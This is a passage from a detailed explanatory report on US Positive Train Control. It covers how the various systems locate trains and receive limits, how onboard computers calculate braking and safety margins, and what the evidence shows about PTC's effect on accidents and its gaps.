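An onboard computer that acted on old information could let a train pass a signal that had since turned red. According to Vieira and colleagues, I-ETMS therefore puts a time limit on the information it receives, with very different limits for signals and office orders.

If the computer receives no report from the wayside unit at a signal or switch for more than 16 seconds, it assumes that the device is in its most restrictive state. For a signal that can show stop, the computer then prepares to stop the train. A radio fault can therefore halt a train at a green signal, but an old "clear" message stays in force for no more than 16 seconds, in which a train at 40 mph travels 939 feet.

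The back office can relay reports from most units when their own radio messages do not get through. Some units have no radio and depend entirely on this relay. On lines with such units, losing contact with the back office for 16 seconds can stop a train as it approaches a signal.

Orders from the office stay valid for longer. Messages are sent every three minutes, and the computer disengages after missing three in a row, about nine minutes after the last one it received. Before disengaging, it asks the crew to acknowledge that PTC is about to stop protecting the train. If they do, the train can continue without that protection, but if nobody responds, the computer stops it.

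It is sensible to treat the two differently because a signal can change at any moment, while a speed limit or work zone often lasts for hours, and the crew should already have the order by voice. But if the link to the office fails just before the dispatcher issues a new speed limit, the computer could keep using the old limits for up to nine minutes. A train at 40 mph would travel six miles in that time, and only the voice order would protect it.

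### Other designs

Amtrak's ACSES finds the train's position with transponders, small devices fixed between the rails. As a locomotive passes over a set of transponders, it reads a message that identifies the signals and permanent speed limits ahead and gives their distances and the steepest relevant slope. The locomotive does not need a complete map of the route, because each set provides enough information to reach the next.

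On the Northeast Corridor, Amtrak met the PTC requirements by adding ACSES to two systems already in place. Cab signals use coded electric currents in the rails to repeat the signal aspect inside the locomotive, and other equipment enforces the speed for each aspect.

When the computer on an ACSES train receives data about an interlocking signal ahead, it sets up a stop there. It removes the stop only after receiving a favorable code through the rails or a radio message confirming that the signal is clear. Temporary speed limits also come by radio, from a server in the dispatching office. At the time of the 2014 study, ACSES had no separate work zone function like the one in I-ETMS, so dispatchers protected workers by holding the signals at both ends of the work zone at stop.

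Transponders give a train's precise position and show exactly which track it is on. ACSES also depends less on radio, which it needs only within about three miles of an interlocking. If the radio fails, the codes in the rails can still let a train through at full speed. Light and colleagues admire the design, but they report that the large freight railroads were firmly against installing and maintaining transponders on tens of thousands of miles of track. That is understandable, since they would also have needed a reader on every locomotive, and most of their lines did not have cab signals to build on.

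The Incremental Train Control System (ITCS), which Amtrak uses in Michigan, is closer to I-ETMS. It uses GPS and wheel sensors, with two satellite receivers on each locomotive so that the computer can compare them and detect a fault in either. The locomotive loads its map by radio before departure and checks it again at each wayside controller, every five to seven miles. Each controller sends a message every six seconds with the signals, the speed limits and a GPS correction. If the locomotive receives no message for 20 seconds, the train must slow to restricted speed.

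(The Federal Railroad Administration's 2022 guide describes ITCS as using transponders. This is probably a mistake, because the agency's own list of PTC types calls it a GPS system, and Light and colleagues report that its designers decided against transponders at the outset.)

ITCS also communicates with road crossings, which I-ETMS did not do in 2014. It can start the warning lights and gates earlier for a fast train. If the gates have been down for more than two minutes, it reduces the train's limit from 110 to 79 mph, because drivers may be thinking about going around them. After five minutes, the limit falls to 15 mph.

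ITCS was slow to perfect because it relied so heavily on radio. It took 16 years to reach its goal of running passenger trains at 110 mph, while ACSES took seven years to reach 150 mph. For several years, weather and seasonal foliage interfered with the original 900 megahertz radios in Michigan. The system became reliable enough only after Amtrak rebuilt the network with 220 megahertz radios and overlapping coverage.

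Enhanced Automatic Train Control (E-ATC) is an upgrade for railroads that already had automatic train control. The older equipment uses track circuits to send the speed command for the train's current block through the rails, so the train has less need to calculate its exact position. Each railroad then adds whatever else it needs to perform all four PTC functions. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, several railroads with little need for interoperability use E-ATC.

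| System | How it locates the train | How it receives signal information | How it receives temporary speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-ETMS | GPS, wheel sensors and a stored map | Radio from wayside units | Radio or cellular network, from the back office |
| ACSES | Transponders in the track | Codes in the rails, with radio near interlockings | Radio, from an office server |
| ITCS | GPS, wheel sensors and a stored map | Radio from wayside controllers | The same radio message |
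| E-ATC | Mainly by block, through track circuits | Codes in the rails | Depends on what the railroad has added |

### Crossing onto another railroad

Freight trains often run from one company's network to another's without changing locomotives, and PTC has to keep working as they cross. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, both companies are responsible for this, the host for the system it chooses and the tenant for the equipment on its locomotives.

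When a train runs from one I-ETMS railroad onto another, much of the preparation happens before the trip. The engineer selects both railroads during initialization, and the computer obtains the track data and orders for each. After crossing the boundary, the tenant's locomotive has to find its position on the host's map, interpret data from the host's wayside units and accept orders from the host's back office. It must also apply the host's rules where they differ, such as a 15 mph cap on restricted speed instead of 20 mph.

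For this to work, the companies must keep their radios, message formats and software compatible. If an improvement to one railroad's system would affect the safety functions of another system that works with it, the railroad must first ask the Federal Railroad Administration to approve an amendment to its safety plan.

Crossing between different types of PTC is harder. A locomotive with only I-ETMS cannot read ACSES transponders, and one with only ACSES lacks the map and GPS equipment that I-ETMS needs. Amtrak mostly uses I-ETMS away from the Northeast Corridor, so a locomotive that runs both on and off the corridor needs equipment for both.

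Another solution is to put two systems on the same track. In 2014, Norfolk Southern planned to use I-ETMS for its freight trains on parts of the Northeast Corridor, together with the existing speed control, while other trains there used ACSES. The freight railroad doesn't have to fit transponder readers to its locomotives, but the track needs equipment for both systems. Suppliers can also adapt one design to work like another. The Federal Railroad Administration has approved the design of a version of ITCS that is interoperable because it includes the same capabilities as I-ETMS.

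## How does the onboard computer decide when to brake?

Once the onboard computer has the limits for the track ahead, it repeatedly estimates where the train would stop if full braking began at that moment. If the train would stop well before the next limit, the computer leaves the braking to the engineer. If the estimated stopping point plus a safety margin reaches the limit, the computer applies the brakes.

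*Development of an Operationally Efficient PTC Braking Enforcement Algorithm for Freight Trains* (Brosseau, Moore Ede and colleagues, 2013), a study for the FRA, describes how an early freight system estimated stopping distance. The computer adds up the forces that would act on the train just after braking began and calculates how quickly they would slow it. From this it predicts the train's speed and position a moment later, and it repeats the step until the predicted speed reaches zero. It then starts a new prediction from the train's current position.

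### Warning, then braking

The engineer's display shows the train's position and the end of its authority, and gives a warning as the train approaches that point. If the engineer does not act, an alarm sounds in the cab. The computer brakes only if the engineer responds to neither the warning nor the alarm.

When the speed limit drops ahead, I-ETMS predicts how fast the train will be going when it reaches the lower limit. According to *Freight Train Positive Train Control Braking Enforcement Algorithm Research and Testing* (Pate, Anaya and Brosseau, 2019), the system warns the engineer if the predicted speed is 3 mph over that limit and brakes if it is 6 mph over. For a 25 mph slow order, a predicted speed of 28 mph would trigger a warning and 31 mph would trigger braking.

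The computer uses the train's air brakes. A pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train, and letting air out at the locomotive makes a valve on each car press the brake shoes against the wheels. The drop in pressure takes time to travel, so the front cars start braking before the rear ones. By Brosseau and colleagues' formula, the brakes take about 78 seconds to reach full force on every car of a 5,000-foot train, and more than two and a half minutes on a 10,000-foot train. Many long trains have extra locomotives in the middle or at the rear, an arrangement called distributed power. These locomotives also let air out of the pipe, so the brakes take hold sooner.

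An engineer usually starts with a light brake application, sees how the train responds, and adds more if needed. The computer waits until nothing less than full braking would be enough, so it has to predict the train's response without first trying a lighter application.

### What the computer knows about the train

Before the trip, the railroad's office sends the locomotive a short description of the train. It typically gives the weight behind the locomotives, the train's length, how many cars are loaded and how many are empty, the number of axles, and the number and position of the locomotives. The description leaves out much of what determines stopping distance.

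| What the estimate depends on | How well the computer knows it |
|---|---|
| Speed and position | Well, from its own measurements |
| Slope of the track | Well, from the track database |
| Length | Fairly well, from the office |
| Weight | Roughly, because railroads rarely weigh the whole train on a scale |
| Force of the brakes | Roughly, from the numbers and types of cars |
| Time for the pressure drop to travel | Roughly, from the train's length |
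| Share of brakes working | By assumption |

Brake force is one of the hardest quantities to estimate. Some cars have a device that weakens the brakes when the car is empty, to keep the wheels from sliding. This lets builders give the car stronger brakes for when it is loaded. In Pate and colleagues' example, a fully loaded 286,000-pound car has 31,460 pounds of brake force with the device and 22,800 without it. The computer had data on how many cars were loaded but not on which ones had the device, so it had to use an estimate toward the low end.

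The same train in the same conditions stops in nearly the same distance each time. Brosseau and colleagues stopped a loaded 90-car train six times from about 30 mph on level track, and it took an average of 2,409 feet, with a standard deviation of only 10 feet. Most of the uncertainty in the predicted stopping distance therefore comes from what the computer does not know about a particular train, and better information can reduce it.

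### The stopping distance

A simple formula shows how the main factors combine:

stopping distance = v × t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the train's speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold, and a is the rate at which they slow the train. The first term is the distance the train covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. In the formula, the brakes reach full force all at once after the delay, whereas the onboard computer models their gradual build-up.

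As an illustration, take a train moving at 50 mph (22.35 meters per second) on level track, with a 10-second delay and a braking rate of 0.20 m/s²:

22.35 × 10 + 22.35²/(2 × 0.20) ≈ 220 + 1,250 = 1,470 meters

That is a little over nine-tenths of a mile, which is realistic for a fairly short freight train. A loaded 40-car train in the Pueblo tests took 5,051 feet (1,540 meters) to stop from the same speed. A longer train would need a longer delay in the formula, and every extra 10 seconds adds more than 220 meters to the stopping distance.

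On a descent, gravity works against the brakes. A 1 percent slope reduces the braking rate by about 0.098 m/s², to 0.102 m/s². This roughly doubles the braking distance, from 1,250 to 2,450 meters, and brings the total stopping distance to about 2,670 meters. The train would also gain speed before the brakes took hold, adding over 200 meters more. On a 2 percent descent, a train with brakes this weak would hardly slow down, because gravity would cancel nearly all of the braking.

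The braking part of the stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the same train would stop in about 420 meters from 25 mph on level track.

### The safety margin

The estimated stopping distance of 1,470 meters is an average, and some trains have weaker brakes or more weight than the computer assumes. If the computer began braking exactly 1,470 meters before a red signal, about half of all trains matching that description would run past the signal. The computer therefore has to start braking earlier.

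Suppose that actual stopping distances follow a bell curve around the estimate, with a standard deviation of 10 percent, or 147 meters. To stop 99.5 percent of trains before the signal, the computer needs a margin of 2.58 standard deviations, about 380 meters. It would therefore begin braking 1,850 meters from the signal, which would give the engineer 17 fewer seconds to act first.

Under the same assumptions, raising the share of trains that stop in time to 99.9995 percent would lengthen the margin to about 650 meters. An earlier joint project between the freight railroads, the government and Illinois used that percentage as its standard. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Development of an Adaptive Predictive Braking Enforcement Algorithm* (2009) gives a comparable example of a 1,750-foot (about 530-meter) margin for a freight train stopping from 60 mph.

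The earlier project also had a standard for stopping close to the limit. At least 90 percent of trains were supposed to stop within 500 feet of it from speeds up to 30 mph, or within 1,000 feet from higher speeds. With so much uncertainty about each train, the computer could not meet both this standard and the safety standard, because a margin large enough for safety made most trains stop much too early.

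### How much safety is enough?

Brosseau and colleagues could find no statistical justification for the 99.9995 percent standard, so they calculated what different standards would achieve. Four large railroads had reported 820 cases of trains exceeding their authority in 2007 and 2008, and these had led to 12 accidents, or six a year. The researchers estimated that an engineer making this mistake would miss the warning on the display 40 percent of the time, and would then miss the alarm 20 percent of the time. If braking stopped the train in time in 99.5 percent of the remaining cases, the number of accidents would be:

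6 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.0024 a year

This is one accident every 417 years.

| Trains that braking stops before the limit | Estimated time between accidents |
|---|---|
| No PTC | 2 months |
| 95 percent | 42 years |
| 99.5 percent | 417 years |
| 99.9995 percent | 416,667 years |

They recommended 99.5 percent, and later tests of I-ETMS used that target.

The estimates of how engineers respond are weak because they come from an analysis of only 27 accidents, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. Even if every engineer ignored both warnings, the 99.5 percent standard would mean only one accident about every 33 years. A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes PTC is switched on and has the right information. Because that is not always the case, the true interval must be shorter than 417 years, but a stricter braking standard would not prevent accidents that happen when PTC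 is off or has the wrong information.

### Testing the calculation

Railroads could not test enough real trains to measure a failure rate of one in 200, so the Pueblo researchers simulated the stops with an established computer model of train movement. They varied 22 factors at random, including the weight of each car, the type of brake valve and the air temperature. The simulations covered 4,262 combinations of train, speed and slope.

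In track tests, the model's predicted stopping distance was within 4 percent of the measured one in four of five comparisons. In the fifth, with a 10-car train, the prediction was 15 percent too long, perhaps because one or two unusual cars make more difference in a short train.

A simulated train failed the safety test if it ran past the limit. Its stop was "excessively short" if it stopped more than 500 feet before the limit when braking from below 30 mph, or more than 1,200 feet before when braking from a higher speed. The table includes early results from Wabtec, which supplies the I-ETMS onboard system.

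| Version | Stopped before the limit | Stopped excessively short |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier joint project | 99.994% | 75.06% |
| Pueblo researchers' final version | 98.91% | 8.24% |
| Wabtec, without brake force from the office | 99.66% | 40.27% |
| Wabtec, with brake force from the office | 99.03% | 32.31% |

The researchers' version cut excessively short stops by almost 90 percent but narrowly missed the safety target, so part of the gain came from accepting more overruns. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the simulations of the earlier version left out trains that carry shipping containers and truck trailers.

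In every simulation, the train kept going until the computer braked, so these percentages show how early the computer would brake. They only indirectly measure how often it would interfere with an engineer who was planning to stop, and they do not mean that PTC needlessly stopped three-quarters of trains. The scenarios deliberately included steep slopes and other extremes. Later Federal Railroad Administration research used data from the railroads to weight the scenarios.

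### Reducing the early stops

Much of the early braking came from counting the same risk twice. The earlier version assumed, for example, that only 85 percent of the brakes were working, which is the legal minimum during a trip. It then added a safety margin to this and other pessimistic assumptions. The researchers instead based the estimate on a typical train and relied on the safety margin to cover uncertainty.

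They also changed how the computer calculated the margin, which had depended only on speed, so at 40 mph it was nearly 1,000 feet for any train on any slope. The new formulas also use slope, weight and length. For a loaded 15,000-ton train that is 7,000 feet long and has distributed power, the new margin at 40 mph on level track is about 430 feet.

Another change was to use the emergency brakes as a backup. After ordinary full braking begins, the computer keeps estimating where the train will stop. If it predicts an overrun, it applies the emergency brakes, which slow the train faster. The normal margin can then be smaller because it no longer has to cover the very worst trains. In a July 2012 test of the backup at Pueblo, a loaded 75-car train going 68 mph took nearly two miles to stop and came to rest 54 feet before the limit.

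The researchers also developed adaptive versions, which measure how the particular train behaves. When the engineer applies the brakes normally, the computer measures how quickly the train slows and calculates its braking force. It also times the pressure drop along the train. An early version estimated weight separately, but the researchers removed that estimate because the brake measurement already corrected for most errors in weight.

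Adaptive braking helped, but by itself it was not responsible for most of the improvement. Pate and colleagues added the brake-force measurement to the researchers' improved version and compared the results. These are for speeds of 30 mph or more:

| Train | Excessively short without the measurement | With it |
|---|---|---|
| One type of car throughout | 9.00% | 7.86% |
| Mixed freight | 14.58% | 14.06% |
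| Containers and trailers | 5.89% | 4.87% |

For trains with one type of car, it also raised the share that stopped before the limit from 99.35 to 99.80 percent. But the computer can't measure anything until the engineer uses the brakes, and the result may be out of date if the weather or rail conditions change. Having the office estimate the brake force from records of each car reduced early stops more, to 6.55 percent for trains with one type of car, although these trains then fell slightly short of the safety target.

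I-ETMS also improved. The last version in Pate and colleagues' report met the safety target for every type of train. Depending on train type and speed, 15 to 20 percent of simulated trains stopped excessively short with the emergency backup on, and 28 to 44 percent did with it off.

### Overruns and unnecessary stops

Braking too late can let a train run past a red signal, while braking too early usually only delays it, so it makes sense to accept many more early stops than overruns. But the 820 violations in 2007 and 2008 amount to about one for every million miles that trains traveled on signalled track. Trains approach signals and speed limits far more often than that, and the engineer is almost always about to brake properly. Even then, the engineer has to brake early enough to keep the computer from applying the brakes itself.

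The Alaska Railroad's tests in May 2015 show how early the computer can brake. On a 2.15 percent descent, a loaded coal train going about 25 mph needed 1,700 to 1,940 feet to stop under full braking. I-ETMS began braking more than 4,100 feet before the limit every time. If an engineer had planned to start braking at 4,000 feet, the computer would have braked first, even though 4,000 feet was twice the distance that full braking needed. On a climb at 20 mph, the same train stopped about 170 to 260 feet before the limit.

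*Train Control & Communication Research* (Alibrahim, 2019), a presentation on the FRA's research program, lists cautious braking calculations among the reasons PTC stops or slows trains unnecessarily. Vieira and colleagues found that early braking can also reduce the number of trains a line can carry. It limits how late fuel-saving throttle software can begin slowing a train.

Accounting for dynamic brakes is sometimes a better way to avoid these stops than reducing the margin. These brakes use the locomotive's motors to slow the train, and engineers often use them to control speed on long descents. A calculation that omits them will predict an overrun even when the engineer has the train under control. Wabtec added them to the I-ETMS calculation, and in a December 2013 test an engineer used them to stop a train three times without the computer intervening. Earlier versions had intervened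 in the same situation.

Relying on more of the train's equipment adds the risk that some of it won't work as assumed. In one railroad's demonstration with a train of just a few cars, the I-ETMS braking calculation included the locomotive's air brakes. But the engineer was already using the dynamic brakes, and a device on the locomotive kept the two from working together, so the train ran past its limit. The railroads decided that PTC braking should override the device.

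Crews also had trouble pulling up close to a red signal at low speed using only the locomotive's air brakes. I-ETMS did not include these brakes in its calculation during such an approach, so it stopped trains that the engineer was already stopping. Wabtec and the railroads were still working on this problem when Pate and colleagues wrote their report.

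## Has it made railroads safer, and which accidents are beyond it?

PTC has probably made the accidents it targets much rarer, but the published evidence is limited for a system that cost about $15 billion. The NTSB's count of preventable accidents ends in 2019, before installation was complete. Railroads report their enforcements to the FRA, but the agency does not seem to publish national totals. No peer-reviewed study seems to compare accidents before and after PTC. Passenger railroads may get one, because the Transportation Research Board's *Quick-Response Research on Long-Term Strategic Issues* includes a project on how PTC has affected commuter and intercity lines.

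The evidence so far is the industry's accident rates, a few statements from railroads and officials, and a rough estimate of how many accidents would have happened without PTC.

### The industry's accident rates

Rush and Moscoso (2026), who both work for the Association of American Railroads, report in *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* that train accidents per million train-miles have fallen 31 percent since 2005. They write that PTC has helped reduce the most catastrophic types of accident, but they do not estimate how much of the decline is due to PTC.

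A month later, the Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025* (2026) put the fall at about 40 percent. The two figures are consistent because the rate dropped another 14 percent in 2025, and 0.69 × 0.86 is 0.59, or 41 percent below the 2005 level.

The timing of the decline does not fit PTC well. Rush and Moscoso also report a 13 percent fall since 2023. If their data end in 2024, as the match with the later figure suggests, the rate in 2023 was only about 21 percent below its 2005 level, and it then fell about as far in two years as in the previous 18. Railroads finished installing PTC in 2020, so something else must explain most of the recent improvement.

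The association also reports accidents by cause and location. In this table, the 2024 figures for human error and the main line are calculated from the 2025 figures and that year's change.

| Type of accident | Fall in rate, 2005 to 2024 | Fall in rate, 2005 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All train accidents | 31% | About 40% |
| Caused by track | 49% | 53% |
| Caused by human error | About 27% | 41% |
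| On main lines | About 35% | 37% |

Accidents caused by defective track fell the most, although PTC does little to prevent them. Accidents caused by human error, which include nearly all those PTC targets, had fallen less than average by 2024, four years after railroads finished installing PTC. Main lines, where railroads installed it, have done slightly worse than the industry as a whole.

Most of the 2025 improvement also came from yards and other track off the main line, where PTC is mostly absent. Accidents fell by 14 percent overall that year, but main-line accidents fell by only 2.8 percent. If the association measured all the rates in the same way, main-line accidents account for at most 2.8 points of the overall fall, so at least four-fifths of it came from other track.

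PTC can prevent too few accidents to have much effect on these rates, so they don't show that it has failed. The joint FRA and industry group identified 728 preventable accidents between 1988 and 2001, or about 52 a year. Railroads were reporting more than 2,000 train accidents a year at the time, so only 2 or 3 percent were preventable. Eliminating all the preventable ones would barely show in a rate that can change by 14 percent in a year. The industry's trend is good news about railroad safety in general, but it is almost no evidence for or against PTC.

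### Why an enforcement is not an accident avoided

Counting the times PTC has stopped a train might seem a more direct test. Each stop is a distinct event because the crew cannot cancel a PTC brake application and must wait until the train has fully stopped before releasing the brakes, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026).

US railroads must report PTC enforcements to the Federal Railroad Administration every three months. The agency's form, the *Quarterly Report of PTC System Performance*, has one code for any enforcement and another for a prevented accident. A railroad uses the second code when it judges that "it is reasonable to assume" PTC prevented an accident or incident. Railroads also report the number of train-miles run under PTC, so the agency can calculate how often enforcements happen.

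The Federal Register notice *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024), which explains why the FRA wanted to keep the reports quarterly, describes these counts as a way to evaluate PTC's effect on safety but gives no totals. The FRA published some figures from the same reports on how often PTC fails to start in a 2024 proposal to change its rules. Railroads can ask the FRA to keep their reports confidential.

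Even a published total of enforcements could be inaccurate. Railroads using two of the approved PTC designs did not have to report enforcements until January 2023, so earlier totals would be incomplete. The reporting form's instructions also separate enforcements from prevented accidents, but a heading on its data sheet puts both under the same code. A railroad that followed the heading would report a single number for both.

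The bigger difficulty is that most enforcements probably do not prevent an accident. The engineer may have been about to slow down anyway, or a trackside radio may have stopped transmitting. In *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study*, Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026) considered unnecessary stops and slowdowns important enough to model the delays they cause.

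Even when an engineer would have run past a red signal, the track beyond it is usually empty. Of the 820 violations that four railroads reported in 2007 and 2008, only 12 led to accidents, or one in 68. Suppose a railroad reports 1,000 enforcements, 100 of which stopped a train that would otherwise have passed its limit. At the 2007–2008 rate, one or two of those 100 trains would have had an accident without enforcement.

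Enforcement counts can also miss accidents that PTC prevented. If an engineer sees the warning on the display and brakes in time to avoid a violation, the railroad has no enforcement to report. Brosseau and colleagues' rough estimates of how engineers respond imply that the warning alone would prevent the violation in 92 percent of cases, so warnings may account for most of PTC's benefit.

The number of enforcements is a poor measure of safety because it can rise when engineers make more mistakes, when a software update makes the system brake earlier, or when radios fail.

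The number of violations would be a better measure. Passing a red signal creates a real risk of an accident, even if most violations don't lead to one, and violations are common enough for a change to be visible. In an interview by Vantuono (2024), in *PTC*, CSX vice president Carl Walker reported a "significant decrease" since 2020 in signal violations, in trains entering limits without permission and in speeding. PTC should have this effect if it works, and a railroad is in a good position to know whether it has. But Walker gave no figures, and CSX had spent $2.4 billion on the system by 2020, so it has an interest in calling it a success. The claim would be much stronger if CSX published violations per million train-miles for each year, separately for lines with and without PTC.

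### Could it be luck?

The NTSB investigated 154 accidents over 50 years that PTC could have prevented, or about three a year, which gives a rough idea of how many to expect without it. Their severity varied greatly. According to the NTSB, a 1996 collision near Silver Spring, Maryland, killed 11 people, and a 2003 derailment on Chicago's Metra commuter railroad injured 47 when a train was going 68 mph where the limit was 10 mph.

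The rate was somewhat lower in the decade after the 2008 act, when the NTSB counted 22 accidents, or 2.2 a year. This is the better baseline because it is more recent. It may even be slightly low, because some lines already had PTC by then. From the start of 2021 to early December 2026 is about 5.9 years, so the expected number is:

2.2 × 5.9 ≈ 13 accidents

If accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k accidents when 13 are expected is:

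P(k) = e⁻¹³ × 13ᵏ / k!

For no accidents at all, this is e⁻¹³, or about 1 in 440,000.

The actual number since 2020 is uncertain, because neither the NTSB nor the FRA seems to have updated the count. At least one accident might belong in it. On March 2, 2024, a Norfolk Southern train moving at restricted speed hit the rear of another. The NTSB concluded that the lack of PTC safeguards for such movements contributed to the collision, according to Trains' *NTSB report on NS rear-end collision urges FRA to finish research*. The PTC that the law requires is not designed to prevent that kind of collision, so the accident belongs in the count only if the count includes accidents that a better system could have prevented.

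The table therefore gives the chance of each of several possible totals. The last column assumes that only half of the 13 accidents would have happened on lines that now have PTC and in situations it covers.

| Preventable accidents since 2020 | Chance of so few if 13 were expected | Chance if 6.5 were expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 440,000 | 1 in 665 |
| 1 or fewer | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 89 |
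| 3 or fewer | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9 |
| 6 or fewer | 1 in 39 | About 1 in 2 |

If the true number is zero or one, luck is a very unlikely explanation, even with the lower baseline. If it is three, whether luck could plausibly explain it depends on which baseline is right. Zero would have at least a 5 percent chance only if the expected number were about three or lower, which is less than a quarter of the number implied by the rate in the decade after the act.

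The table does not show that the NTSB chooses which accidents to investigate, so the count used in the calculation could fall just because the agency opened fewer cases. The NTSB is unlikely to ignore a collision that kills several people, but it could easily pass over a minor one.

A stronger test would be to repeat the broader review by the FRA and industry group for the years since 2020. At the old rate of 52 preventable accidents a year, there would have been about 300 by now. With that many, chance would rarely change the total by more than about 11 percent, so the review could detect even a modest effect. Railroads already report the cause of each accident to the FRA, so the main work would be classifying the accidents.

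### What else changed

Ruling out luck would not prove that PTC was responsible, because railroads changed in other ways over the same period.

Lower traffic could explain part of the drop in accidents. When fewer trains run, engineers have fewer chances to miss a signal and there are fewer other trains to hit. If train-miles were a quarter lower than in the baseline decade, for example, the expected number of accidents would fall from 13 to about ten, and the chance of having none would still be only about 1 in 17,000. Collisions may fall faster than traffic, because each one needs two trains in the same place, but traffic would have to drop by far more than a quarter to explain the whole change.

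The gradual rollout also makes it harder to compare safety before and after PTC. PTC was operating on 87 percent of the required miles by June 2019, according to METRO Magazine's *FRA report finds PTC progress continues to be steady* (2019). By the end of that year, it was in operation or in trial service on 96.3 percent, according to METRO Magazine's *FRA report finds industry on path to meeting PTC mandate* (2020). A study that treated everything before December 2020 as "before PTC" would therefore include a year or two when most of the network already had it, and would probably underestimate its effect.

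Because lines got PTC at different times, a study could check whether the accidents PTC is designed to prevent fell on each line when its system was switched on, while staying the same on lines still waiting. Changes that affected the whole industry, such as a recession, would show up on both groups of lines. The study would have to account for the order of installation, which railroads did not choose at random. Some may have started with their simplest lines, and others with their busiest.

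Other safety measures have improved too. Rush and Moscoso describe trackside detectors, automated track inspection and better training, including more than 70 locomotive simulators at BNSF. The Association of American Railroads attributes part of the 2025 drop in human-error accidents to automation, monitoring systems and operating practices.

Most of these measures do not explain well why the accidents PTC targets would fall. Better track inspection does not stop a train from running past a red signal. Training might, but human-error accidents overall fell by only 41 percent over 20 years. If the accidents PTC can prevent have dropped from 13 to one or two, they fell by about 85 to 90 percent in a much shorter time. It is hard to see what could have caused this other than equipment that brakes the train automatically.

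Another, simpler reason to believe PTC works is that engineers tested its braking before and during its introduction. In the later I-ETMS simulations, at least 99.5 percent of trains stopped before the limit. A system that does this on most main-line trips should prevent most of the collisions and speeding derailments in the NTSB's files. The lack of good accident statistics makes the size of the effect uncertain, but it is little reason to doubt that PTC prevents accidents.

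The NTSB shares this view. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, called PTC "undoubtedly a safety win" when the board published a 2023 report on the system's remaining gaps, according to Trains magazine. The board had long campaigned for PTC, so its approval is not surprising, but it also criticized the system.

### Crossings and trespassers

PTC was not designed to prevent the accidents that cause most deaths on US railroads. In GAO's 2013 report, road crossings and trespassing accounted for 95 percent of rail-related deaths. The other 5 percent includes deaths from defective track, failed equipment and yard accidents, which PTC was not designed to prevent either, so it could have prevented only some of the remaining deaths.

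PTC can slow a train approaching a crossing with faulty lights or gates, but that does not help when a driver ignores a working warning or a vehicle gets stuck on the tracks.

These deaths need different remedies. Rush and Moscoso point to North Carolina, which installed barriers down the middle of the road and gates that block the full width of the road on both sides of the tracks, so that drivers could not weave around them. Driver violations fell by 98 percent in the best case, and Rush and Moscoso report that deaths also fell at the upgraded crossings. Nationally, crossing deaths are down 34 percent since 2000, but the Association of American Railroads says crossing incidents were essentially flat in 2025.

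The North Carolina result makes it more plausible that the money spent on PTC could have saved more lives at crossings, although the crossings that are easiest to improve may already have gates.

### Broken rails, failed bearings and East Palestine

PTC also does not prevent derailments caused by defects in the track or the train. A train can run within every signal and speed limit and still derail because a rail breaks or a wheel bearing fails. The American Public Transportation Association, which represents passenger railroads, lists these derailments among the accidents PTC does not prevent, along with crossing collisions and trespassing (APTA, 2021).

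The best-known recent example is the February 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, in which a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous materials caught fire. The likely cause was an overheating wheel bearing, and Fortune (2023) noted that PTC is not designed to prevent this kind of accident. Bearings let the axles turn freely under the weight of the car. When one wears out, friction heats it until it fails, and the wheels can no longer support the car properly. PTC checks the train's speed and position, which do not show that a bearing is getting hot.

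Railroads use trackside heat detectors to find such bearings. PTC can act on an alarm from a detector connected to it, but more PTC would not fix detector spacing that is too wide to catch a bearing before it fails, or an alarm temperature that is set too high.

PTC similarly offers partial protection against broken rails. On signalled track, a complete break can interrupt the electrical circuit and turn the signal red, which PTC then enforces. PTC cannot detect crooked or badly supported track if the current still flows, and it cannot help if the rail breaks under the train.

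The industry's progress here has come from inspection. Rush and Moscoso report that the rate of accidents caused by broken rails has fallen 44 percent since 2000. One large railroad's automated inspection portals, which photograph passing trains, flagged more than 25,000 mechanical defects in 2024, including 85 critical ones. Like counts of enforcements, these counts don't show how many accidents were prevented, because most of the defects would not have caused one.

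### Yards, track workers and lines without PTC

PTC also doesn't prevent most yard accidents, because the mandate covers only main lines. Yard crews spend much of their time pushing cars, throwing switches by hand and coupling trains. Mistakes in this work usually happen at low speed and do less harm than a main-line collision, but they can still kill a worker on the ground.

Some passenger terminals have exceptions too. In its 2023 report, the NTSB called these exceptions obsolete and asked the FRA to work with railroads to remove them by using newer technology.

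Track workers have PTC protection only if someone sets up a work zone for them. Railroads also use train approach warning, in which a lookout watches for trains and tells the others when to get clear. With this method, the dispatcher has no zone to enter into the system, so PTC lets trains through at normal speed, and the workers' lives depend on the lookout. The NTSB's *Letter to CEOs of the Class I railroads*, written after PTC was complete, argued that continuing to use this method where PTC was available was undoing the benefit of decades of investment. This is one of the easier gaps to close, at least technically, because the equipment is already there. The drawback is mainly delays, since a work zone can hold up trains that a lookout would let pass.

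Finally, many lines do not have PTC. Rush and Moscoso say it covers just over 40 percent of the US network, while GAO's larger estimate of the network's size gives about 36 percent. Coverage varies by company. CSX, for example, has PTC on about 64 percent of its network. The lines without PTC generally carry less traffic, so their share of accidents is probably smaller than their share of the mileage.

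Federal rules keep the most dangerous cargoes off most of this track. Walker of CSX says that, with limited exceptions, materials toxic to inhale can travel only on lines with PTC. This makes a repeat of the chlorine release at Graniteville much less likely on an unequipped line. But a crew that meets a misplaced switch on such a line may still have no more protection than the Graniteville crew had.

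## How often does it fail, and what happens then?

When PTC fails, a train either waits or continues, usually at a lower speed, with only its crew and the signals to keep it safe. Published figures suggest failures affect few trips, but they leave out many failures. A single fault in a shared computer can also disable PTC on every train on a railroad.

### What counts as a failure

Railroads report three types of failure to the Federal Railroad Administration, on the same quarterly form they use for enforcements. An initialization failure occurs when PTC does not start on a train before the train enters track where the law requires PTC. A cut-out occurs when the system shuts itself off during the trip or someone with permission turns it off. A malfunction occurs when part of the system does not do what the rules require, such as when a trackside radio stops transmitting.

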